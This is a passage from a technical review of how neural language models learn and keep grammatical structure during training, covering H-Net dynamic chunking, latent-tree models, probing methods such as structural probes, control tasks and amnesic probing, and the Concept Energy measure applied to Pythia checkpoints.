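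Training on the task did give the Gumbel model some preferences, mostly for groups that were convenient for the network to process. It gave almost no probability to merges that would make the tree unnecessarily deep, and spread its probability fairly evenly over the rest. Words in its trees had an average depth of 4.1, compared with 5.7 in the parser's trees. In a shallow tree, each word passes through fewer steps before reaching the classifier, which may make it easier for the network to preserve the sentence's content. The model also merged the first two words of a sentence 77% of the time, which is right for a sentence beginning "The cat" but not for one beginning "Kings frequently". It handled negation more sensibly, joining words like "not" to the next word about 67% of the time, compared with 34% for random trees.

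The two parts of the network also train together, which could make an early chance preference for certain trees hard to undo. Once the combining part has trained on left-branching trees, a more linguistic tree may earn a lower reward just because it is unfamiliar. The policy then learns to avoid such trees, so the combining part never gets the training it needs to make use of them. This would explain how a segmentation can stay stable without being the best available, though the random-tree result suggests that the combining part can adapt quite broadly if it is trained on varied enough trees.

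These experiments examined only trained models, so the trees may have been more phrase-like at an earlier checkpoint, as the chunks were in the chunk-gate network. The experiments do show that a network can finish training on a language task and perform it well while grouping words in a way that matches grammar no better than chance.

### How H-Net divides bytes into chunks

The task might constrain the grouping more if each group took substantial computation. Most language models split text into tokens with a fixed procedure before training begins. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net, which reads bytes and learns to divide them into chunks as the rest of the model trains. An English letter or space takes one byte, so running a large network at every byte would require a lot of computation. H-Net runs its large main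 network once per chunk and uses smaller networks for the individual bytes.

First, a small encoder turns each byte into a vector that reflects the text so far. Two learned linear maps then produce vectors q(t) and k(t) at each position t, and H-Net compares neighbouring positions to get a boundary probability:

p(t) = ½ · (1 − cos(q(t), k(t−1)))

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the probability p(t) is near 0 for similar neighbours and near 1 for dissimilar ones. A new chunk starts wherever p(t) is at least 0.5. The formula is based on the idea that the representation should change sharply where one meaningful unit ends and another begins.

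H-Net then downsamples the sequence by keeping the encoder's vectors at the boundaries and dropping the others. The main network processes this shorter sequence, so the encoder has to store the important information from the earlier bytes in the vectors that remain.

Dropping a vector is an all-or-nothing step, so a slight change in p(t) would usually leave the output unchanged, and training would have no gradient to follow. H-Net deals with this by smoothing the main network's outputs. If z(j) is the output for chunk j and P(j) is the probability at its boundary, the smoothed output is

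z̄(j) = P(j) · z(j) + (1 − P(j)) · z̄(j−1)

A confident boundary, with P = 1, leaves the chunk's output unchanged. An uncertain one, with P = 0.5, averages that output equally with the smoothed output before it. Training can therefore adjust P(j) gradually to reduce the prediction error. Hwang and colleagues say smoothing also keeps the model from overfitting to poor chunks early in training. The latent-tree models run the same risk of early lock-in. When Hwang and colleagues removed the smoothing, the compression ratio swung widely throughout training and predictions became much worse.

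Finally, H-Net copies each smoothed output to every byte position up to the next boundary and adds a transformed copy of the encoder's vector. A small decoder then predicts the next byte. The encoder's vectors reach the decoder directly, so bytes inside a chunk keep their detail, unlike words inside a chunk in the chunk-gate network.

### Holding down the number of boundaries

Nothing in the prediction loss charges the network for running the main network more often. H-Net therefore has a second loss that sets a target of one boundary per N bytes:

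L = N/(N − 1) · [(N − 1)·F·G + (1 − F)·(1 − G)]

F is the fraction of positions that are boundaries and G is the average boundary probability. With N = 6, the loss is 1 when F and G are both 1/6, 1.8 when both are 1/2, and 6 when every byte is a boundary. F is computed by counting, so it has no gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to G is N(NF − 1)/(N − 1), which is positive when F is above 1/N, so training then lowers the boundary probabilities. Hwang and colleagues multiply the loss by 0.03.

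Like the auxiliary loss on the chunk gate, this loss controls only the number of boundaries. The networks still tend to produce more boundaries than the target. The table includes results from two later papers that retrained H-Net, *SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026) and *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026).

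| Network | Weight of the ratio loss | Target bytes per chunk | Actual bytes per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Net, one stage (Hwang and colleagues) | 0.03 | 6 | 4.8 |
| H-Net, two stages (Hwang and colleagues) | 0.03 | 9 | 7.0 |
| H-Net (Neitemeier and colleagues) | 0.03 | 5 | 3.95 |
| H-Net (Neitemeier and colleagues) | 1.0 | 5 | 4.97 |
| H-Net, small (Dang and colleagues) | 0.03 | 9 | 5.68 |

The prediction loss seems to favour extra boundaries, as the chunk gate's task loss did, presumably because each one gives the main network another chance to contribute. But the penalty here is strong enough to keep boundaries scarce, and with a weight of 1.0 it holds them almost exactly at the target. Because boundaries are scarce, the network benefits from placing them well. Hwang and colleagues tested a version with a boundary after every sixth byte regardless of content, and it needed 0.780 bits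 to encode each byte of new text, compared with 0.755 for the learned boundaries, a substantial gap for this measure. The segmentation therefore matters much more here than it did for the latent trees.

### Words more than phrases

In the one-stage H-Net, most boundaries fall at spaces. When Hwang and colleagues deleted some of the spaces, the network often still started a new chunk between the words, so it has learned more than a rule about the space character. A version with a fixed rule that cuts at spaces and similar characters scored the same, 0.755, even though its average chunk length was different. Learning the boundaries from the task therefore gave no measurable advantage on English text.

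The two-stage version places one H-Net inside another. The first stage cuts at spaces and after the first few letters of a word, since the rest is then easy to predict. The second stage groups these pieces into larger units. In Hwang and colleagues' illustration, these units include the noun phrase "the backbone", which is a good chunk in the linguistic sense, and the fixed expression "such as", as well as many single words and the list marker "(ii)".

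A rough calculation suggests that multi-word groups are uncommon among the second-stage chunks. These chunks average 7.0 bytes, while a fixed rule that cuts English text at spaces gives chunks averaging 6.0 bytes. A second-stage chunk therefore covers about 1.2 space-separated units, whereas the linguistic chunks in the CoNLL test data average about 1.7 tokens. The datasets differ, and the averages could come from a mixture of long and short chunks, but the learned units look closer in size to words than to phrases. Phrase F1 against reference chunks would be a much better test, but Hwang and colleagues relied mainly on illustrations.

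H-Net is also at a disadvantage in finding phrases because it must place each boundary without seeing the text that follows, which it is trying to predict. When it reaches "fish" in "deeply fried fish", the phrase may be complete, or "fish" may modify a later noun, as in "deeply fried fish cakes". Ends of words are easier to detect, because a space marks them as soon as it appears. The chunk-gate network read the whole sentence before placing any boundary.

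### Boundaries at hard-to-predict bytes

If boundaries serve to allocate computation, they should fall where prediction is difficult. Neitemeier and colleagues measured this with boundary enrichment, B, which is the average surprisal of the byte just after a chunk start divided by the average surprisal of all bytes. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave a byte, so it is high for unexpected bytes. B is about 1 when boundaries are placed without regard to difficulty.

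Their retrained H-Net had a B of only 1.19. It tended to start a chunk on the first letter of a word, so the main network's fresh output helped to predict the second letter. The modified model, SOMBRERO, usually started the chunk on the space before the word, so the extra computation helped to predict the first letter, which is harder. Its B was 3.035. With one boundary per five bytes, roughly 61% of its total surprisal came just after a chunk start, compared with about 24% for H-Net.

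Most of the change came from giving the boundary probabilities a better gradient. H-Net smooths over chunks, so its smoothing step passes no gradient to positions where it placed no boundary. Neitemeier and colleagues copied the main network's outputs to every byte before smoothing, so that the smoothing involved every position. This change alone raised B from 1.19 to 2.61 and lowered bits per byte from 0.670 to 0.657. The boundaries moved even though the task and the target ratio stayed the same, so where a network segments its input can depend on how the gradient reaches the segmenter as well as on what the task requires.

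They then added a loss that directly rewards boundaries at difficult positions. It penalises the squared difference between the boundary probability and 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct next byte. This raised B further but improved prediction very little.

The advantage disappeared in larger models. With 2.19 billion parameters, H-Net needed 0.6126 bits per byte and SOMBRERO 0.6128, although their B values were still far apart, at 2.0 and 3.1. Neitemeier and colleagues suspect that stronger encoders and decoders make the main network less of a bottleneck, so the placement of boundaries matters less. This is consistent with the results for random trees, which did little harm when another component had already supplied context. The task may constrain segmentation less as the rest of the network improves, which would make phrases less likely to persist in a large model trained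 on the task alone.

B also measures difficulty, not grammar. The other statistics in *SOMBRERO* describe how varied the chunk lengths are, how much the density of boundaries drifts through a text, and whether neighbouring boundary decisions depend on each other. None compares the boundaries with words or phrases. In one illustration, SOMBRERO reads the digits 1 to 9 repeatedly and soon stops placing boundaries inside the sequence except where a digit is missing, whereas a grammatical unit would keep its boundaries however predictable it became.

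### What the training curves cover

Hwang and colleagues plot prediction quality and compression ratios over training, but they describe where the boundaries fall only in the finished model. They say H-Net's lead over a standard token-based transformer grows because H-Net keeps refining its chunks. The curves don't establish this, because the version that always cuts at spaces also overtook the transformer, though its boundaries could not improve. It did so after 200 billion bytes instead of 100 billion, and by the end of training at that scale it was slightly ahead of even the one-stage H-Net, at 0.726 bits per byte to 0.728.

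Neitemeier and colleagues come closer to tracking the boundaries. Their training curves include the prediction loss at the first bytes of chunks, which is higher when boundaries fall at positions that are harder to predict. But such a curve can change even if no boundary moves. Suppose a model always cuts at spaces. As it learns to spell, its predictions improve faster for letters inside words than for first letters, so B rises although the segmentation stays the same. To determine whether the boundaries moved, one would have to compare them on the same text at different checkpoints.

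Dang and colleagues deliberately raised the target chunk size during training. They held it at 5 bytes per chunk for the first 60% of training and then raised it gradually to 6.5, reasoning that a model should learn fine detail before it learns to compress. They also specified a 5% boost to the target whenever the recent loss fell below 0.05. That boost probably never took effect, because the final models' loss was still about 0.76 bits per byte, unless Dang and colleagues measured the recent loss on some other scale.

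Their largest model scored 0.760 bits per byte, slightly better than the 0.766 of an H-Net with a fixed target of 6. Yet the average chunk was almost the same length in both, at 4.37 and 4.35 bytes. In the smaller of their two main comparisons, the adaptive model ended with shorter chunks than the fixed one (4.52 bytes against 5.58), despite its higher final target. It therefore ran the main network more often, which could explain some of its gain.

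Dang and colleagues track chunk length over training, but their only evidence of where the boundaries fall is one illustrated passage from the trained models. In it, the fixed-target H-Net splits "checking" after "ch" and breaks "model" into three pieces, whereas the adaptive version keeps both words whole. This is an improvement in finding words, but it is little evidence about phrases. Three groups have trained versions of H-Net, and one reported boundaries mainly at spaces, another at the first letters of words, and the third inside words. Their data and settings differed, and illustrations can be unrepresentative, but this disagreement resembles the one between runs of the Gumbel model.

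If boundaries do follow surprisal, they should keep moving as a model learns. Early in training, "as" may be hard to predict after "such", so a boundary between them would be useful. Later, the model can predict "as" easily, and the two words can share a chunk. Multi-word units would then appear late and grow with training, the opposite of what happened to the chunk gate. But these units would more often be common expressions than grammatical phrases, because a noun phrase with an unexpected noun would still need a boundary before that noun.

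## How probes and learning curves measure structure over training

Ordinary language models have no chunk gate or H-Net boundaries to read, so researchers train probes on their activations or test their predictions at a series of checkpoints. Either score can change even if the structure hasn't, and a steady score doesn't rule out a change in structure.

### From activations to a chunk score

To build a linear probe for chunk labels, researchers run sentences with known chunks through the model and record the hidden state of every word at one layer. A word split into several tokens has several hidden states. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the last token's state, while *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) averages them all.

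The probe has a vector w, with one weight for each number in the hidden state h, and a bias b. It uses the same function as the chunk gate to convert w·h + b into p, the probability that the word starts a chunk.

Training the probe adjusts w and b to make the correct labels more probable, without changing the language model. Researchers then score the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on.

Suppose the six probabilities for "The cat ate deeply fried fish" are 0.97, 0.08, 0.91, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.10. Cutting before each word whose probability is at least 0.5 gives (The cat) (ate deeply fried fish). Five of the six labels are right, but only one of the two proposed chunks is, so phrase F1 is 0.4. If the probability for "deeply" rises to 0.55 at the next checkpoint, F1 jumps to 1, although the surprisal of that label falls only from 1.25 bits to 0.86. Over a whole corpus, such jumps mostly average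 out unless many words cross the threshold together. Plotting the average surprisal of the labels next to F1 would show whether a sudden change in F1 comes from a gradual change in the probabilities.

A high probe score may be little evidence that a model has learned phrases unless it is clearly above the part-of-speech baseline, which was about 77 on the CoNLL test. Running the same probe on the model's input vectors, before any layer has mixed in context, gives a useful comparison.

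Probe accuracy is also limited when the model reads from left to right. In "the old man sat", the word "man" continues a chunk, but in "the old man the boats" it is a verb and starts one. The hidden state at "man" is identical in both cases because the model hasn't read the next word, so more training can't remove this kind of error.

### Reading a tree from distances

A chunk probe labels each word separately. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) designed a probe that recovers a whole dependency tree. It uses the distance between each pair of words, which is the number of links on the path between them in the tree. In the cat sentence, "ate" and "fish" are one link apart, while "ate" and "deeply" are three links apart, although they are neighbours in the text. These distances are enough to rebuild the tree, because two words are linked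 exactly when the distance between them is 1.

The probe is a matrix B that maps each hidden state to a shorter list of numbers, often 64 of them. The distance between words i and j is then

d_B(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two mapped vectors. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) sets out the training objective. It averages |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)| over all pairs of words in a sentence, where d_T is the distance in the tree, and adds up these averages over the training sentences. A single matrix has to work for all of them.

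Squared distance can represent any tree exactly. Each link can be a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, with the root at zero and every other word at the sum of the links that lead to it from the root. The difference between two words is then the sum of the links on the path between them, some with a minus sign, and by Pythagoras its squared length is the number of links. The path from "The" to "deeply" has two links to "ate" and three more to "deeply", so their squared distance is 5. Ordinary distance can't represent a tree exactly if a word has three or more neighbours, because three points can't each be at distance 1 from a centre and at distance 2 from one another.

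To score the probe on a new sentence, one computes the distance between every pair of words and joins the words into the tree with the smallest total length. The score is the share of correct links. Hewitt and Manning found trees in BERT and in ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, but not in baselines such as ELMo's input vectors, which contain no context. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post that explains the method, cautions that a probe can show only whether a model encodes syntax in a form the probe can extract.

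*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the distances were designed to capture whether two words are linked, but not the link's type or direction. A second probe can supply the direction by making ‖Bh‖² match each word's depth in the tree, since the deeper of two linked words is the dependent. The share of correct links also doesn't measure how well a probe recovers chunks. In the cat sentence, a probe that got only the three links inside the chunks right would score 60%, even though it had linked the words within every chunk correctly.

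### Ruling out a probe that learns the task by itself

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it may learn the task from them while using little from the model beyond each word's identity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure of this called selectivity. They give each distinct word form a random label, so "fish" might be labelled B wherever it occurs, and "the" might be labelled I. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

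Even a linear probe can memorise labels for many words. A classical result is that a linear classifier on d numbers can usually fit arbitrary yes-or-no labels for up to about 2d points. With hidden states of 1,024 numbers, that would be about 2,000 word types, enough to cover most of the words in ordinary English text. More powerful probes don't solve the problem. Li and Subramani found that a small non-linear network predicted words' base forms slightly more accurately than a linear probe, but with lower selectivity.

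The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but substantially more selective on the second.

Selectivity can be negative even for information that a model encodes. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve properties through the training of two language models. Selectivity was below zero at every checkpoint for two of them, a word's distance from its head and its depth in the tree, because word identity was so easy to read that the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Yet selectivity for both rose steadily because the models were encoding more about them.

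Voita and Titov took another approach in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which Li and Subramani describe as balancing a probe's complexity against its performance. The description length is the total number of bits used to send the chunk labels to someone who already has the activations. The first batch takes one bit per label. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, in which a label that the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far before compressing each new batch.

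This total can differ between two checkpoints even when final accuracy is the same. Suppose a fully trained probe needs 0.3 bits per label at both checkpoints. At the early one, it reaches that level after 100 labels, which take 1 bit each, so sending 1,000 labels takes 100 + 900 × 0.3 = 370 bits. At the late one, labels 101 to 500 still take 0.8 bits each, so the total is 100 + 400 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.3 = 570 bits. The chunks have become harder for the probe to extract, but final accuracy alone would not show this change.

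### Removing what the probe reads

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They used a linear probe to find the directions that encode a property, removed those directions from the hidden states, and measured how the model's performance changed. For a single direction w, the removal is

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) · w

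After this, w·h′ is zero for every word, so the probe can't distinguish the words. If a new probe still finds the property along another direction, researchers repeat the removal until new probes do no better than chance. Removing many directions harms a model whatever they encode, so a fair test compares the result with the effect of removing an equal number of random directions.

Predictions could get worse after the removal even if the model didn't rely on chunks. Determiners such as "the" usually start a chunk and nouns often don't, so removing the directions for chunk boundaries would also erase information about parts of speech. The case that the model relied on chunks would be stronger if restoring only the chunk information repaired the predictions.

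The test also has to measure the model's own output. Li and Subramani added vectors to hidden states to change a word's inflection, for example from the past tense to the "-ing" form. In most models, their probe's classification switched in at least 98% of cases, but they say they did not measure the effect on what the models write.

### Repeating the measurement at checkpoints

Researchers often use Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, for this work because its public checkpoints run from the first steps of training to the last, at step 143,000. PolyPythias adds training runs of the smaller Pythia models with nine other random seeds.

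Wang and colleagues used 19 checkpoints of the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained new probes for every property at every layer and checkpoint, three on the real labels and three on random ones. Retraining tests whether the information is available in any linear form, while a frozen probe, trained at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to the others, tests whether it is still encoded in the same way. If the hidden states were rotated, as in the earlier example, only the frozen probe would fail.

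A frozen probe can also fail simply because every hidden state has shifted by the same vector v. This shift changes the probe's output by w·v for every word, which moves some words to the wrong side of the threshold. Subtracting the average hidden state at each checkpoint prevents this.

Most of the 19 checkpoints come early in training. Their step numbers double from 1 to 512, then from 1,000 to 128,000, and the last checkpoint is at step 143,000. The first ten therefore cover less than 0.4% of training. This spacing is useful for studying how structure appears, since models change fastest at the start and checkpoints every 10,000 steps would miss most of that change. It is less suited to studying whether structure is later lost, because almost half of training falls between steps 64,000 and 128,000, and a structure could weaken and recover in that interval without any checkpoint showing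 it.

Training several probes with different random seeds shows how much of a change is noise in the probing, but not whether the model would have developed the same way in another training run. Other runs matter if a structure seems to vanish in one. PolyPythias makes it possible to compare training runs for small models.

Researchers often reduce a curve to a single onset. Wang and colleagues take the interval with the steepest rise per unit of log time. If M(t) is the score at step t, they find the pair of neighbouring checkpoints with the largest value of

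(M(t₂) − M(t₁)) / (log t₂ − log t₁)

and place the onset at √(t₁ · t₂), the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The alternative is a threshold, such as the first checkpoint at which the score reaches 0.80, or 90% of its final value. An invented curve shows how far apart these can be.

| Step | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

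The onset is step 181 if defined by the steepest rise, step 2,000 if defined by a threshold of 0.80, and step 256 if defined by a threshold of 90% of the final score. If the score had stayed at 0.84 to the end, the onset under the 90% threshold would have been step 1,000, so the later loss makes the structure seem to appear earlier. The other two definitions give the same onset whether or not the structure survives. A study of persistence therefore has to report the peak and final scores as well.

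### When accuracy falls and selectivity rises

Li and Subramani found that two standard measures, probe accuracy and selectivity, gave conflicting evidence about whether a model was losing information. They trained probes to predict a word's lemma, or base form ("walk" for "walked"), at checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7.3 billion parameters, from step 5,000 to step 734,000 of 928,000. Accuracy was highest at the early checkpoints and lower later, while selectivity generally rose. Pythia-6.9B showed a similar pattern.

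If accuracy on the real labels falls while selectivity rises, accuracy on the control labels must have fallen by more. In a hypothetical case, if real accuracy dropped from 0.90 to 0.80 and control accuracy from 0.85 to 0.68, selectivity would rise from 0.05 to 0.12.

The control labels here belong to exact word forms, so "walk" and "walked" usually have different ones. Falling control accuracy means the forms have become harder to tell apart. This affects lemma accuracy less, because a probe doesn't need to distinguish forms that share a lemma. Li and Subramani similarly interpret the trend as the model moving away from surface forms during training. The results don't simply show that the model loses lemmas or gets better at them. A probe on the finished model still identified the lemma with an accuracy of 0.88 a quarter of the way up the layers and 0.76 at the top.

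Some of the fall could come from the probe. Li and Subramani used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, with the same penalty throughout. Multiplying all the activations by c has the same effect as dividing the penalty by c², so if activations grow or shrink over training, the penalty effectively weakens or strengthens. Rescaling the activations to a standard size at each checkpoint would rule this out.

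Accuracy and selectivity agreed much better for inflection, such as plural or past tense. Accuracy was already high at the first checkpoints and improved slightly, while selectivity rose quickly and then levelled off. The conflicting results for lemmas are a good reason to plot real and control accuracy as separate curves, since the difference between them can rise while both are falling.

### Grammar tests and curves that turn back

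Behavioural tests do not use probes. The best known for English grammar is BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, including the earlier pair about girls who insulted themselves. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. None of the sets directly tests whether a model can identify where a chunk begins. Graichen and colleagues report that the best model in their review matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. Median scores were above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for several categories that also involve meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. They caution that averages over BLiMP give equal weight to very different kinds of tests.

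Wang and colleagues compared BLiMP's subject–verb agreement tests with a probe on Pythia-410M. The probe used the hidden state just before a verb to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. By the steepest-rise measure, onset came at step 297 for the probe and step 1,414 for BLiMP accuracy.

The early part of the probe's rise may have little to do with subjects, so it doesn't establish that the model represented agreement well before using it. A baseline that uses only the last token before the verb has an accuracy of 0.847, compared with 0.669 for always guessing the more common answer. Every sentence has at least one noun between the subject and verb whose number is the opposite of the subject's, so a probe can probably do well by predicting the opposite of the last noun's number. The probe passed the last-token baseline, reaching 0.93, only after roughly 1,000 steps, which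 is much closer to the BLiMP onset. Selectivity does little to correct for this, because control scores hardly changed in most of these experiments, and subtracting a nearly constant number doesn't move the steepest rise.

Models can also show a behaviour temporarily during training. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), Chang, Tu and Bergen found that a model's predictions first approach the overall frequencies of words and then move away from them. The predictions then do the same with the frequencies of words given the previous word, and later with those based on longer contexts.

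Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in Pythia. The predictions were closest to plain token frequencies at step 256 in the 410-million-parameter model and at step 128 in the larger one. At the end of training, a probe could still explain 89% of the variation in log frequency among tokens it had not trained on. The model still had this information but relied on it less, so its predictions alone might wrongly suggest that the information had been lost.

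Scores on grammar tests can also fall during training. Bunzeck and Zarrieß, in *Fifty Shapes of BLiMP* (2024), found that scores rise smoothly on many of the tests but follow U-shaped or erratic curves on others, which an average over the whole benchmark hides. The stages that Chang and colleagues describe suggest one possible cause. After "the keys to the cabinet", a model that relies on the previous word will prefer "is" to "are". Its accuracy on such sentences may therefore drop when it starts to use word pairs and recover when it learns to find the subject. Such a drop need not mean that the model has lost phrase structure, since it may not have learned any yet.

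The table lists the main ways in which these measurements can mislead, with a check for each.

| Mistake | Cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Kept structure looks lost | The model re-encodes the structure, so a frozen probe fails | Retrain the probe at each checkpoint |
| | The structure moves to another layer | Probe every layer |
| | The structure is no longer linear | Add a small non-linear probe with its own control task |
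| | Word identity becomes easier to read, which lowers selectivity | Plot real and control accuracy separately |
| | Many words slip just below the probe's threshold | Plot the average surprisal of the labels |
| | Another habit, such as relying on the previous word, overrides the structure in the output | Probe the hidden states as well as testing behaviour |
| Lost structure looks kept | A retrained probe works out the chunks from words or parts of speech | Compare it with a probe on the input vectors and a part-of-speech baseline |
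| | The information is still there, but the model no longer uses it | Remove it and measure the model's predictions |
| | Real and control accuracy fall together, so selectivity stays level | Plot them separately |
| | Nearby words are enough to pass the grammar test | Use sentences in which nearby words point to the wrong answer |
| | An average over layers or tests hides a fall in some of them | Plot each layer and test separately |
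| | The study reports only when the structure appeared | Report the peak and the final score |

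## What probes find across language-model pretraining

Researchers who probe language models during pretraining usually find that grammatical information becomes readable early and stays readable. Among the results below, only the decline in lemma accuracy might resemble the collapse of the chunk gate, and that decline is ambiguous. But most of the results concern parts of speech and links between words rather than phrases, and a steady probe score doesn't show whether the training loss still helps maintain the structure.

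### From taggers to subspaces

One of the first studies of this kind, *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2019), compared a recurrent language model throughout its training with separately trained networks that predicted tags such as parts of speech. Instead of probes, it used SVCCA, which finds directions in two networks whose activations rise and fall together over the same words, so individual neurons don't need to match. The language model's recurrent layers became more similar to a tagger's during training, while its input vectors became less similar. Someone who looked only at the input vectors might have concluded that the model was losing information about the tags.

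Two later studies probed transformers during pretraining. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2020) followed ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and found that its linguistic knowledge didn't generally keep improving. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that RoBERTa, also related to BERT, acquired linguistic knowledge quickly and stably, and facts more slowly. These results are consistent, since a model that learns most of its grammar early has little left to gain from further training. According to Graichen and colleagues' summary, a 2023 review by Chang and Bergen also concluded that language models acquire rich syntactic representations early in pretraining.

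A probe's score can stay the same while the information it reads moves to different directions in the hidden state. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the subspaces that their probes used at different checkpoints. A probe's subspace is the set of directions in the hidden state that affect its output. They measured the principal angles between subspaces, the first of which is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. In the earlier invented example, the first number of the hidden state marks chunk starts early in training and the second number marks them later, so the angle is 90 degrees even though a newly trained probe succeeds both times. In real models, they found that subspaces for different kinds of information emerge, share directions for a while and later separate.

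The angle between probes from different checkpoints can be large even if the model hasn't reorganised its grammar. Training may have rotated the whole hidden state, or the information may be available along several directions, so that even two probes trained on the same checkpoint use different ones. Training probes with different random seeds on one checkpoint and comparing them would show how much of the angle comes from this second cause.

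### How Concept Energy works

None of these measurements shows whether training is still acting on a structure. Wang and colleagues introduced Concept Energy to get closer to this. The measure combines a probe's subspace with information about how the model's prediction error depends on its hidden states.

The first ingredient is the gradient of the loss. Suppose the model has read "The cat ate" and has to predict the next token. Its hidden state h at some layer is a list of d numbers. The gradient g is a list of the same length, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding number in h increases. Along any direction u of length 1, the loss changes at the rate g·u. The square of this rate measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in h along u, regardless of whether the loss rises or falls.

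Wang and colleagues collected gradients from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text, with up to eight predictions from each, and averaged their outer products:

G = (1/N) · Σ g gᵀ

N is the number of predictions, and g gᵀ is the d-by-d table of products between all pairs of entries in g. The matrix G, called the average gradient outer product, gives the sensitivity along every direction u, because uᵀGu is the average of (g·u)². The sum of its diagonal entries, tr(G), is the average squared length of the gradient, which is the total sensitivity over all directions.

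The second ingredient is the probe's subspace. A probe for C classes has C weight vectors, but adding the same vector to all of them leaves its probabilities unchanged, so it has only C − 1 independent directions. The part-of-speech probe distinguishes 16 tags and therefore uses 15 directions, out of 1,024 in Pythia-410M. If the columns of U are k perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the share of the total sensitivity that falls inside it is

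π = tr(UᵀGU) / tr(G)

A random subspace of the same size would capture k/d of the sensitivity on average. Wang and colleagues compare the observed share with this figure on a logarithmic scale and call the result Optimization Engagement:

OE = log₂(π / (k/d))

The probe may still have found directions that mostly identify individual words, and the loss is likely to be sensitive to those for reasons unrelated to grammar. They therefore compute the same quantity for a control probe trained on random labels, and subtract it:

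Concept Energy = OE(real) − OE(control)

The two probes have the same number of directions, so k/d cancels and Concept Energy is log₂(real share / control share). For example, if the part-of-speech subspace captures 2.0% of the sensitivity and the control subspace captures 1.3%, Concept Energy is log₂(2.0/1.3), or about 0.62 bits. It is zero when the two shares are equal.

### Still readable after the peak

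Wang and colleagues followed twelve concepts, none of which is a phrase or a chunk. Five are statistics of word sequences, such as how common a word is. Three concern meaning: named entities and the broad senses of nouns and verbs. The other four are syntactic: a word's part of speech, the type of its link to its head, the length and direction of that link, and the word's depth (the number of links between it and the root).

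Probe scores usually rose and then held steady, but Concept Energy for most of the syntactic and semantic concepts in Pythia-1B peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, within the first 1% of training. It then declined but stayed above zero. Concept Energy for depth kept fluctuating.

The table gives results for the four syntactic concepts in Pythia-410M. The first three numeric columns cover all layers and checkpoints from step 64 on. Relative sensitivity is the real share divided by the control share, computed from the median energy.

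| Concept | Median Concept Energy (bits) | Relative sensitivity | Measurements above zero | Layers with more than one peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.38 | 1.30 | 100% | 0% |
| Type of link | 0.18 | 1.13 | 91% | 8% |
| Length of link | 0.16 | 1.12 | 93% | 50% |
| Depth | 0.08 | 1.06 | 76% | 75% |

The part-of-speech result is the most secure. To check it, Wang and colleagues split the training sentences in half and trained separate probes on each half. In 23 of 24 layers, the energy peaked at the same checkpoint for both sets of probes, so the peak doesn't depend on one particular probe.

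The result for depth is much weaker. Wang and colleagues normally subtract the average hidden state before training a probe. When they skipped this step, the median energy for depth fell from 0.08 to 0.02 bits, and only 54% of the measurements were above zero. They estimate that the energy of a random 15-dimensional subspace varies by about 0.05 bits by chance. The depth probe has fewer directions, which makes it noisier, so some of its fluctuation may be noise even after they average over several probes. They also advise caution about interpreting Concept Energy when selectivity is negative, as it is for depth.

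Concept Energy for word frequency rose in the middle and later parts of training, especially in deep layers, even though the model's predictions had moved away from plain word frequencies long before. The measure therefore does not inherently produce an early peak followed by a decline. The median for word frequency from step 64 on was 1.01 bits, meaning the loss was about twice as sensitive to the frequency subspace as to its control.

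### Present, shaped and used

Unlike a probe score alone, these curves distinguish whether a concept is still present (decodability) from whether small changes along its directions still affect the loss more than small changes along the control's (Concept Energy). For most syntactic concepts, both hold throughout most of training, but the effect on the loss relative to the control weakens after the early peak.

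Concept Energy can decline while the model still uses the concept. Suppose the loss is (a − 1)², where a is a single number in the hidden state. At a = 0, the loss falls at a rate of 2 as a rises. Once training has brought a to 1, the slope is zero, but setting a back to 0 would still raise the loss from 0 to 1. In the same way, the loss can become insensitive to small changes in a feature because the model has learned to set it correctly. Concept Energy is also a share of the total, so it falls if the loss becomes more sensitive to other directions while its sensitivity to the concept stays the same.

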